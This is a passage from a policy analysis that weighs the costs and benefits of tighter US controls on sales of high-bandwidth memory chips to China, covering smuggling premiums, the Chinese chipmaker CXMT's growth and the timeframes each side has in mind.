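Supporters of this view can also point out that, after the November rule, the Chinese AI developer Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia processors in Indonesia, and Tencent expected a delay to its Hunyuan models (Radar Digital, *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million*, 2026). Those controls concern processors, but these setbacks suggest that Chinese developers cannot easily replace what they lose under a tighter rule.

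Critics can point out that the extra $3,000 a stack goes to smugglers and brokers, not to Samsung or SK hynix, and pays for finding the next route when officials close this one. Bong similarly said that Chinese demand and black-market prices make the trade in Nvidia's chips hard to stop. He also warned that China could respond to tighter controls by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that many manufacturers need.

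The ban also gives CXMT a home market with little foreign competition. High prices let CXMT keep making HBM while most of its output is unusable, and it learns from every batch. On this view, Washington gets a short delay but strengthens the Chinese memory industry, as Chinese buyers switch permanently to domestic suppliers. Alibaba is already using more of its own chips, Radar Digital reported.

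The argument about CXMT is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe how quickly the company would have developed HBM if Korean stacks had stayed on sale. The Chinese government wanted a domestic supply of AI chips before the HBM ban, and the worldwide shortage would have raised prices even without the ban. US controls on chipmaking machines also hold CXMT back.

The two sides also have different periods in mind. Closing the decoy route would leave Chinese companies with fewer good stacks over the next year or two, while CXMT is still struggling with its yields, so a government that cares most about that period has good reason to close the route. Doing so would probably also raise the price CXMT can charge, and a government more worried about the 2030s would want to know how much of CXMT's investment depends on the high price.
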